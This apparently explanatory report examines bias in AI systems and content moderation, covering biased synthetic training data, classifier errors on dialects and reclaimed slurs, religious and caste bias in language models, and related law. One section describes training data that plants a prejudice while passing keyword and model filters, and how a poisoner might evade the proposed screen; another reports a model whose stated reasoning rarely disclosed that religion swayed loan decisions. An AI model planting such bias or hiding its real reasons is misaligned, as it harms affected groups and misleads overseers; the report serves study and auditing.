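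The evidence that filters cause discrimination is weaker. Dodge and colleagues asked a question-answering model 294,000 questions, such as whether the bad driver was an Arab woman or a Jewish woman. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities the model favoured most, and "Arab" among those it favoured least. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera's. This suggests that the choice of sources can affect a model's prejudices, but the evidence is a correlation, and the researchers did not retrain the model on different text.

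Veloso and colleagues gave a small model further training on their queer slang data. The model then predicted such text better and scored lower on a test of anti-queer bias. They had tried five versions and reported the one that improved most on these measures, so the result probably overstates the method's benefit. It shows that adding suitable text can help, but not that a filter caused the original problem.

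Later stages of training may not restore what the filters removed. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) examined the examples of preferred answers used to refine three open models. Fewer than 1% of the prompts in those examples contained grammatical features of African American Language or Singlish, the English of Singapore.

To isolate a filter's effect, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in that filter, then compare how well each works for the affected group. Developers already train small models to compare filters. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes doing so with models of one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The same kind of experiment could test how well each model answers questions written in African American Language.

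Auditing the data alone is not enough, according to *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of synthetic text in African languages. A selection method that led on the main audit measures could still produce only average results when a model was trained on the text.

The missing evidence also matters legally, because a page's absence from a dataset does not show that anyone was treated worse in an area that equality law covers. A claimant would have a stronger case with proof that a hiring model or benefits chatbot misunderstood people who write in a particular dialect.

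### Bias in harmless-looking synthetic text

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic text, which other models have written. It looks cleaner than web text but can pass on prejudice that filters miss. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that a model can pick up a specific prejudice from stories or computer code that never mention the group concerned. The texts had passed a keyword filter and a check by another language model.

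The researchers tested for bias with questions that gave too little information to answer, such as who had probably committed a crime. The correct answer was "unknown", and a model showed bias by choosing the stereotyped person. After training on the stories, three models' bias scores rose by an average of 16 to 25 points at their peak. Their scores on reasoning and programming tests barely changed, so ordinary performance checks would not have revealed the increase in bias.

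The proposed screen looks for a pattern across the whole dataset. It measures how much more likely a model finds each text after reading a sentence that expresses the suspected prejudice:

w = log p(text | prompt, biased sentence) − log p(text | prompt)

The screen then repeats the measurement with 20 control sentences that have the same structure but a neutral meaning. For the stereotype that Muslims are dangerous, one control is "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable." The screen compares the averages:

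z = (average w for the biased sentence − average for the controls) ÷ standard deviation of the controls

It flags the dataset if z is above 3. If the controls average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the biased sentence averages 0.40, z is 4 and the dataset is flagged.

The screen caught 15 of 24 biased datasets and wrongly flagged none of the 12 neutral ones, though with so few neutral datasets, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 22%. It caught all six datasets with a religious bias and five of six with a racial one, but only three of six with a bias against poor people and one of six with a gender bias.

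To use the screen, an auditor has to know which prejudice to look for. The auditor also needs a suitable scoring model, because one from a different family than the model that wrote the text can raise false alarms. A buyer who doesn't know which model produced a dataset may therefore be unable to use the screen reliably. Someone who planted a bias deliberately could also try to evade the screen.

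## Moderation rules on TikTok and the handling of reclaimed slurs

A social media platform's moderation rules can openly single out a group, as TikTok's instructions on disabled users did in 2019. A neutral rule, such as a ban on hate speech, can also disadvantage a group if the software that enforces it misclassifies the group's ordinary language as abuse.

### TikTok's limits on disabled users

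*TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, a December 2019 article by Köver and Reuter for the German site netzpolitik.org, describes leaked instructions to TikTok's moderators. The instructions covered users "susceptible to harassment or cyberbullying based on their physical or mental condition" and listed facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples.

Moderators marked these users' videos "Risk 4", so only people in the same country could see them. For a user in Germany, this cut the potential audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. TikTok also gave the tag "Auto R" to users it considered especially vulnerable. Once one of their videos passed a certain number of views, TikTok stopped recommending it in the For You feed, the stream of videos that people see when they open the app. The videos stayed online, so the users had no obvious sign of the limit.

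Moderators had about half a minute to judge whether someone in a 15-second video was autistic. They also kept a list of 24 "special users" who got the Auto R tag automatically. Some of these users were simply fat, and many displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary.

TikTok told Köver and Reuter that it had adopted the rules early on to counter bullying, that it had meant well and that it had since replaced them. In a statement quoted by Business Insider, it called the rules a "blunt and temporary policy". They were in force until at least September 2019.

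A second leak, in 2020, cast doubt on this explanation. The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* describes instructions to keep videos out of the For You feed if they showed people with an "abnormal body shape", dwarfism or "too many wrinkles", or homes with cracked walls. The stated reason was to retain new users, and the instructions did not mention bullying. A TikTok spokesman nevertheless described the policy as an early attempt to prevent bullying. That explanation fits the first set of instructions, which discussed the harm bullying does, much better than the second.

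### Why a protective aim does not excuse the rule

Treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, even when the intention is good. Under TikTok's rule, a dance video lost most of its potential audience because the dancer had Down syndrome. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a battery maker discriminated by sex when it barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, even though it aimed to protect any children they might have. British law allows organisations to treat disabled people more favourably than others, but does not let them justify direct disability discrimination.

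TikTok didn't ask the people it was shielding from abuse whether they wanted this protection. They lost their audience, while the rule did nothing to the bullies. Constantin Grosch of the disability group AbilityWatch told Köver and Reuter that measures against bullying should restrict the bullying, not its victims. Annika, a woman on the list, had received months of hateful comments after two of her dance videos went viral, but she had also gained thousands of followers, who she said had made her stronger. An optional limit would have let users like her decide for themselves.

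The Equality Act covers the disabled and gay people on TikTok's lists, but not those who are fat or poor. French law also covers physical appearance and economic vulnerability. No court appears to have ruled on TikTok's instructions.

### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

Moderation software can disadvantage a group even if no rule mentions that group. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

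The cause was the mix of training examples, in which the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (3 × 9.6 ÷ 0.5).

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected identity terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the original comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting different identities into the same toxic and harmless phrases. The chance that a toxic sentence scored higher than a harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Adding random Wikipedia passages instead lowered it to 94.6%, so more data alone does not explain the gain. Performance on ordinary comments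 barely changed.

### African American English and the people who label it

Adding harmless examples does less to correct bias against a dialect, because the labels may be wrong. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API, a widely used scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, 95%.

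The researchers trained classifiers on two sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, so the dialect groups are approximate.

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | "Offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | "Abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These false positive rates rely on the crowdworkers' labels, so the true gap could be larger if the crowdworkers wrongly labelled harmless tweets as offensive. Comparing overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. In the smaller dataset, the classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of tweets in white-aligned English, even though it wrongly labelled far more of the African American English tweets as offensive.

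Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction with all five Twitter datasets they tested.

In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when crowdworkers were told about the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Part of the bias therefore came from readers who did not recognise the dialect. Some may also have come from prejudice. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators with more racist beliefs rated such posts as more racist, but found no effect of the annotators' own race.

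### Three hundred posts with slurs

Reclaimed slurs are harder for classifiers to judge than dialect, because the same word can be an attack or a sign of friendship. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an earlier test in which four classifiers correctly labelled only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, though they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

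Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word (a slur against women). For each slur, six to nine members of the targeted group judged the posts. The researchers recruited these annotators through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI, so they are not a cross-section of their communities. Among other things, the annotators had to decide whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming that the person who wrote the post belonged to the group.

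Annotators' assumptions about the author strongly affected their judgments. When they assumed the author belonged to the group, they labeled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses by majority vote. When they were told to assume nothing about the author, 58.5% of their answers called the use derogatory. A moderator who sees only the text often cannot tell which reading is right.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used the 300 posts to audit nine systems: four built for moderation, four general language models, and Perspective API, which is being retired. Language models are replacing classifiers like Perspective API partly because a platform can give them its policy in ordinary words.

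The researchers scored performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reclaimed posts a system finds with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that are correct.

| System | Type | Result with the basic prompt or built-in policy | Effect of adding definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Moderation | F1 of 0; flagged every reclaimed post | Not tested |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Moderation | F1 0.01 above Llama 3 | Not tested |
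| ShieldGemma | Moderation | F1 of 0.45 | F1 rose to 0.64 |
| Omni-Moderation | Moderation | F1 slightly below GPT-4o | F1 rose |
| GPT-4o | General | Highest F1 of the general models | F1 rose |
| Gemma 2 | General | Among the lowest F1 scores | F1 rose |
| Llama 3 | General | F1 0.01 below LlamaGuard 3 | F1 fell |
| WildChat | General | F1 above WildGuard | F1 fell |
| Perspective API | Older classifier | Towards the low end | Not tested |

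Systems built for moderation were not reliably better at this task. WildGuard did worst, but its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots rather than posts like these. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, both when given the added definitions.

All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the audit provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026. It is still relevant to platforms that use older or smaller models to keep down the cost of checking every post.

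### Worse results on the n-word

The audit also measured the systems' agreement with the majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Over all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. If a system with a kappa of 0.30 called 59% of posts reclaimed, it would agree with the majority on about 66 posts in 100, compared with 52 by chance.

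The table compares these results with two findings from Chance and colleagues. The first is how much community members agreed about reclamation, measured on a similar scale. The second is the average gap between Perspective API's score for a post and the share of community members who wanted it reported.

| | b-word | f-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems' agreement with the majority | Highest | Positive for some, negative for others | Below zero for nearly all; the best was 0.04 |
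| Community members' agreement with one another | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Perspective's gap if the author belongs to the group | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Perspective's gap if the author is an outsider | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed in Black communities, but their kappa scores are weak evidence for this. The Black annotators agreed no more than expected by chance, so the majority vote on the n-word is close to random, and even an ideal moderator would score near zero. With only 100 posts per slur, each kappa also has a margin of error of about 0.2.

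Perspective's scores are better evidence. Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. Its scores were fairly close to the ones Black annotators wanted for posts by outsiders, but far from the ones they wanted for posts by other Black people. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates.

The test posts have other weaknesses. Only 146 of the 300 came directly from Twitter, and 141 came from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. DynaHate supplied 65 of the b-word posts but only 32 of the f-word posts, which makes the slurs harder to compare. The audit treated all non-reclaimed uses as derogatory, although some posts used the f-word to mean a cigarette or the b-word to mean a dog.

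### What changed when the prompt included definitions

Chance and Chang gave most of the models a second prompt with definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had already made this assumption, but the basic prompt had left it out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the models the same instruction as the annotators rather than from the definitions.

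The models repeated the wording of the definitions in their explanations, whichever label they chose. Their earlier explanations had cited details such as emojis, hashtags and relationships between people. The new explanations sounded more consistent but gave less information about the post.

ShieldGemma returns only a probability that a post breaks the rules. When the researchers added a sentence to its policy allowing reclaimed language, that probability fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, it fell by 0.15 and 0.13 respectively, almost as much for derogatory uses as for reclaimed ones. ShieldGemma's higher F1 does not prove that it had learned to distinguish the two, because labelling every post as reclaimed would have produced an F1 of 0.74, above ShieldGemma's 0.64.

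### The risk of leaving people exposed

Relaxing a filter for slurs can harm the people the change was meant to help. Suppose 1,000 posts contain a slur, of which 590 are reclaimed uses and 410 are attacks. If the platform flags 20 percentage points fewer of each, it allows 118 more reclaimed uses and 82 more attacks. The people who reclaim the slur and the people attacked with it largely belong to the same group.

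Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongly removing a community's speech and failing to protect the community often have the same cause, which is that systems judge words instead of what a message does. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, an online-safety company. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling the two apart. They also found that if an audit counts only false positives, a system can look fairest in the language it understands worst, because a system that never flags anything in a language has no false positives there, even though it misses every harmful message.

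Weak moderation can cause severe harm. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. An audit therefore needs to report both missed abuse and wrongful removals for each group.

Chance and Chang suggest that human reviewers handle posts whose meaning depends on the speaker, and that the communities concerned help write policy. Reviewers would need more than the text, since even community members often disagreed when they had only the text to judge. A conversation's history or the recipient's reaction might help. Asking users to declare their race or sexuality would provide some of the missing context, but it would create a database of sensitive information, and abusers could lie.

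### Two failed lawsuits against YouTube

In the United States, creators have found it hard to challenge moderation as discrimination. LGBTQ creators sued YouTube in 2019 in *Divino Group v. Google*, alleging that it restricted their videos and stopped them from earning advertising money because of their identity. The court ruled that the First Amendment did not apply because YouTube is a private company, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With YouTube In 'Censorship' Suit By LGBT Content Creators*. The court also held that Section 230, the law Meta invoked over its adverts, barred the claims under California's discrimination law, according to Law Street Media's *Court Stands by Dismissal Ruling in Favor of Google and YouTube*.

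The creators' remaining contract claim relied on YouTube's promise in its guidelines to apply its rules "to everyone equally", whatever the creator's background. But YouTube added this sentence only in 2021, two years after the creators sued. The court dismissed the case for good in July 2023, according to Goldman's *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube*.

Black and Hispanic creators relied on the same promise in *Newman v. Google*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint* (2023) accepts that the promise could be binding and that an algorithm could plausibly break it by discriminating. The creators lost because of their evidence. They compared 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted videos they attributed to white users, but 26 of the 58 came from large corporations.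 In many pairs, the two videos had little in common. For example, one pair matched a video about casting a Black actress as the Little Mermaid with a video of a man playing a holiday-themed video game.

A few of the compared videos were more alike, such as two creators' tutorials on gory Halloween make-up. But the judge noted that the creators had not shown how YouTube treated each person's other videos, so the difference could have been an ordinary mistake. YouTube had also imposed these restrictions before it made the promise. Creators could build a stronger case by uploading closely matched videos from many accounts, as researchers did with résumés, and comparing how often YouTube restricted them.

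### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) gives users some protection without requiring them to prove discrimination. Platforms must explain their restrictions in their terms and enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for fundamental rights. A platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking its rules must tell the user why and whether it used automation. On all but small platforms, users can complain free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. These users can also take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

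A secret limit like TikTok's "Auto R" would be hard to reconcile with these duties, whatever its motive. The Act also requires platforms to disclose the main criteria their recommendation systems use, which would apply even if a platform argued that hiding "unattractive" videos from new users was ordinary ranking and not moderation.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok and YouTube, must also assess every year whether their systems threaten fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and must reduce the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

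The EU's Digital Services Act does not limit how much error rates may differ between groups or prescribe a test for such differences. The largest platforms must publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy for each official EU language. Those indicators could still fail to show that the software misreads a dialect, a group's slang, or a widely spoken language with no official EU status, such as Arabic.

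## Religion in model-written text and in the moderation of Arabic posts

Religious discrimination is harder to audit than sex discrimination. Most employers, lenders and platforms know a person's sex but have no record of their religion, and European data protection law restricts its collection. People also change religion, and two members of the same faith may practise it differently. Software can still detect clues to religion, such as a name, a language, a headscarf in a photograph, a request for halal or kosher meals, or a note that an applicant can't work on Saturdays.

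An auditor without records can change one clue and see whether the output changes, as in the résumé experiments. But clues to religion usually carry information about ethnicity too, so replacing "Emily" with "Fatima" changes both. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models linked white people with Judaism, Black people with Islam and Asian people with Buddhism. Keita and colleagues note that studies of language models seldom include applicants from countries with large Muslim populations, although field experiments have found that employers discriminate against them. Their own test included Arab applicants, but many Arabs are Christian and most Muslims are not Arab.

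Models should sometimes answer people of different religions differently. A Muslim who asks about mortgages, for example, may want one without interest. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tests models on asylum, which can be granted for religious persecution. The test uses 320 pairings of a religious group and a country, and models must choose which group could more reasonably claim asylum. A model that treated every group alike would answer wrongly for countries that persecute only some of them.

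### An unfinished sentence about two Muslims

*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) reports the best-known test of religious bias. The researchers gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, the words "Two Muslims walked into a" and had it continue the text 100 times. Violent words such as "shooting" or "bomb" appeared in 66% of the continuations, compared with 13% to 15% when the sentence was about Christians.

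GPT-3 had learned from its training text to associate Muslims with violence. The weapons and settings it described varied, so it wasn't just repeating a few memorised headlines. The association also appeared in other tasks. When asked to complete an analogy, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" 23% of the time, and "Jewish" to "money" 5% of the time. When asked to expand short photo captions, it could produce a violent story if the caption included the word "headscarf".

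The count of violent texts was crude because the keyword list included "shot" and "ax" and matched parts of words, so "two shots of vodka" or "taxi" would count as violence. But the researchers used the same list for every religion, so these errors are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points.

Abid and colleagues then put a compliment before the sentence, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Across 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent continuations fell from 66% to 46%. With the six best adjectives, it fell to 20%. That is still higher than the figure for Christians, but with only 120 texts the difference could easily be chance. "Calm" made no significant difference, while "luxurious" worked well because it turned the story towards money. Adding a compliment is therefore a poor general remedy, because it changes the subject of the text as well as the bias.

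### From violent stories to subtler preferences

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the test on InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to avoid biased and toxic text. They found few violent continuations and only a weak bias against Muslims. But when they used common names associated with each religion, violent continuations became several times as frequent. ChatGPT, a later model, had a much stronger bias than InstructGPT whether or not the prompt used names, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

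More recent studies use different tasks and models, so their results don't form a single trend with the 66% figure from 2021. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models still linked Islam disproportionately with violence, and often described Islam negatively and Hinduism positively. It also cites an experiment in which models simulated debates between followers of four religions, and the Christian debater won disproportionately often in Arabic, English and Russian.

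*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* found that when GPT-4o-mini invented people, it mostly made them Christian or gave them no religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tested how twenty models responded to people thinking of leaving one religion for another. None urged anyone to convert, but the responses were subtly more favourable to some conversions than to others, even when the researchers rephrased the question. The questions were simpler than real conversations, so it is unclear how much such hints would influence a user.

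### When one sentence changes a loan decision

Bias in a loan decision can do more direct harm than bias in a story, because someone may be refused a loan. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, made two versions of each of 2,500 invented loan applications, identical in finances but with the applicant given a majority religion in one and a minority religion in the other. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved the minority version 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 more loans.

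Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. The strength of the statistical result implies that roughly 350 decisions differed between the two versions, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 in favour of the majority one. Some of these would have differed anyway, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

Claude's written reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical figures, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

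The researchers also tested six other models, but the results do not show that these are free of religious bias. The researchers were looking for hidden biases, so they dropped religion for any model that appeared to cite it openly in more than 30% of the relevant responses, as all six did. Some may have mentioned religion only to call it irrelevant. Another weakness is that a language model wrote the changes and sometimes produced odd combinations, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia.

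This bias runs in the opposite direction from GPT-3's, but the test compared majority with minority religions and did not examine Muslims separately, so Claude could favour minority religions on average and still treat one of them worse.

### Caste and its relation to religion

Caste is a hereditary ranking that developed in Hindu society. Brahmins traditionally stand at the top, while Dalits, once called "untouchables", face exclusion and violence. Caste is not simply religious, because South Asian Muslims, Christians and Sikhs can also inherit a caste, and converts may keep the surname that signals it. India's constitution lists caste and religion as separate grounds on which the state may not discriminate. Britain's Equality Act doesn't list caste, but an appeal tribunal held in 2014 that it can fall under ethnic origins, which are part of the Act's definition of race.

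*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" and overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin" when asked who was clever. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues) found that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, over-represented Hindus in stories about life events in India. *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) found that models under-represented marginalised castes across Indian occupations and districts.

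The Center's own audit covered Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three gave surnames associated with dominant castes, such as Sharma. For a person doing manual scavenging, the illegal but persistent practice of clearing human waste by hand, Grok gave Valmiki, a surname linked to communities forced into that work. Gemini and Claude gave Verma and Kumar. Gemini deleted "Dalit" when polishing the biography of a self-described Dalit researcher, while Grok tended to keep it. The audit doesn't report how many times each prompt was run, and Claude's edits varied between runs, so these examples don't show how often each model responds this way.

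*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) measures stereotyping with questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. It indicates people's identity through associated characteristics instead of naming it. If it keeps the scoring of BBQ, the older test it builds on, the score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that go against the stereotype. A model that gave 70% stereotyped answers, 10% opposite answers and 20% "unknown" would score 0.60.

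| Model | Score when the text only hints at caste |
|---|---|
| Average of open models | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, the highest open model | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest open model | 0.49 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.15 |

Caste had the highest average bias score of any characteristic in the open models. Naming the caste outright did not always prevent the bias: OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B still scored 0.41. When the text contained the answer, scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. The models therefore relied on caste mainly when they had to guess, which is also when a recruiter or lender might be tempted to use a model.

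Such tests may partly measure attitudes to poverty. In *IndiCASA* (2025), a test of Indian stereotypes, models' caste scores were close to their scores for socioeconomic status, while their religion scores were generally lower. Gemma-3 1B, for instance, scored 17.1 for caste and 12.3 for religion.

Little of this evidence concerns decisions. A caste version of the résumé experiment would keep the first name and change only the surname. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested résumés with 80 Indian names and found that yes-or-no answers often stayed the same even when relevant qualifications changed. An audit that compared only shortlists could therefore miss a caste gap that appears in numerical scores.

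### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination of whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. Meta hired the consultancy BSR (2022), which interviewed staff and people affected, and examined internal data and individual cases.

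BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and failed to remove harmful content more often in Hebrew than in Arabic. Meta also missed Arabic posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis, and it wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Software to detect hostile speech | In use, but probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic | None that worked |
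| Human reviewers | May not have understood the dialect | Fluent and likely to know the context, but too few |
| Rules on banned organisations | Affected political speech, because Hamas governed Gaza | Affected fewer users |

The missing Hebrew classifier could by itself produce much of this pattern. Suppose people write 10,000 posts in each language, and 300 posts in each language break the rules. In Arabic, a classifier sends reviewers 1,000 posts, 240 of which break the rules. In Hebrew, reviewers see only the 150 posts that users report, 60 of which break the rules. The reviewers remove every post they see that breaks the rules and wrongly remove 10% of the rest.

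| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts that reviewers see | 760 | 90 |
| Harmless posts removed | 76 | 9 |
| Harmful posts missed | 60 | 240 |

The reviewers are equally accurate in both languages, but Arabic speakers lose eight times as many harmless posts as Hebrew speakers, and four times as many harmful posts stay up in Hebrew as in Arabic. If reviewers also misread the dialect and wrongly removed 20% of the harmless Arabic posts, the number of harmless Arabic posts lost would rise from 76 to 152.

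BSR listed dialect problems only as possible causes for Meta to investigate. Arabic varies widely between countries, and Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke another dialect. The classifier learned from reviewers' past decisions, so it probably repeated their misreadings.

Meta's list of banned organisations had a more direct link to religion. US law forbids "material support" for foreign groups that the government designates as terrorist, and governments' lists focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Meta banned praise as well as support, including praise of a banned group's work in government. It penalised breaches heavily. Users collected "strikes" that could make their accounts harder to find, and strikes from mistaken removals stayed unless the user appealed.

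Such a list can hide ordinary religious speech by mistake. A worker in Meta's outsourced services copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a blocklist. This hid the hashtag from Instagram and Facebook searches, although people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

Jewish users were also at risk. Organisations that track antisemitism reported posts that broke Meta's rules but stayed online. Meta did not count hate speech by target, so it could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased. BSR thought Meta's moderators and policy staff knew too little about the cultures and languages in which such posts appeared.

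### Unintentional bias, and what language reveals about religion

BSR called a bias intentional if the company deliberately treated people differently, and unintentional if a neutral or legally required policy affected some people differently. It found no evidence of racial or religious hostility among the teams responsible, or of any intention to harm a group, but it did find several instances of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

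Rights groups disagreed with BSR about intent. A joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022) refers to Meta's "constant and deliberate actions to censor" Palestinians and their supporters. BSR had better access to evidence about motives, but Meta was paying for its work, and its finding covers only May 2021. A company that learns of unequal errors and doesn't correct them is harder to excuse, even if that still isn't intent in the legal sense.

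BSR's review published no error rates because Meta's data was not reliable enough for detailed disclosure. No one knew what share of posts in each language broke the rules, so part of the per-user gap could reflect differences in what people posted.

Error rates for Arabic posts, even exact ones, would not measure how moderation treats Muslims. A Palestinian Christian in Bethlehem writes in the same dialect as a Muslim neighbour, and the same classifier checks both their posts. Most of the world's Muslims speak other languages, and many Arab citizens of Israel also post in Hebrew. The gap BSR found could reflect language, nationality, politics or religion. An auditor could isolate the effect of religion by submitting pairs of posts in one dialect that differ only in a word such as "mosque" or "church". This test would not require data on anyone's religion.

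### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. According to Lawfare, Meta promised to carry out ten, partly carry out four and study six. It refused to fund public research into how platforms should balance counterterrorism law with their own policies.

In its final update, Meta (2025) reports that it has fully implemented 16 recommendations, including four that it says it was following before the review. In November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritises the post for moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether errors fell.

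Meta dropped the proposal to track attacks by protected characteristic, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, citing limited resources and other priorities. It therefore still has no count of how much hatred of each religious group it misses. Meta also stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for strikes, so a user may struggle to explain in an appeal why a removal was wrong.

### Religious discrimination in law

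A lender that refused applicants because they were Hindu would be discriminating directly. It would probably also be doing so if it relied on a model that changed its decision because of a sentence about religion, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. In the United States, where disparate treatment requires intent, the lender could argue that it had none.

Claims based on clues to religion, such as dress and working hours, are usually claims of indirect discrimination. In *Achbita v G4S* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a company's ban on all visible religious signs was not direct discrimination, because it applied to every belief, but that it could still be indirect discrimination.

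Meta's rules on banned organisations also resemble indirect discrimination. Complying with counterterrorism law is a legitimate aim, but the ban on praising these groups might go further than necessary. BSR asked Meta to consider banning only support for and representation of such groups, which suggests a less restrictive rule was possible. BSR drew no legal conclusions. Users in the EU would face another obstacle, because the EU's equality directives forbid religious discrimination only in employment and training. The directives forbid ethnic discrimination in services as well, so an Arab user might do better to claim on that basis or rely on national law.

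Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that US law on disparate impact at work covers religion, but that claimants seldom use it for religious claims. A likely reason is that employers commonly count staff by race and sex but not by religion, so claimants lack statistics. Many religious groups are also too small for a reliable comparison.

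Religious employees also have a claim that is easier to bring, because one worker can enforce an employer's duty to make reasonable exceptions for religious practice without evidence about a group. The duty applies unless the exceptions would cause undue hardship. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), a clothing shop rejected a Muslim applicant because her headscarf broke its dress code. The Supreme Court held that she needed to show only that the shop's wish to avoid making an exception was a factor in its decision.

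That route may not work as well against software. Abercrombie's staff suspected that the headscarf was religious, but a program can mark down everyone who is unavailable on Saturdays without anyone suspecting a religious reason, because the employer may never see the application. An observant Jewish applicant might then need to rely on disparate impact, whose rules the Justice Department's 2026 opinion seeks to narrow.
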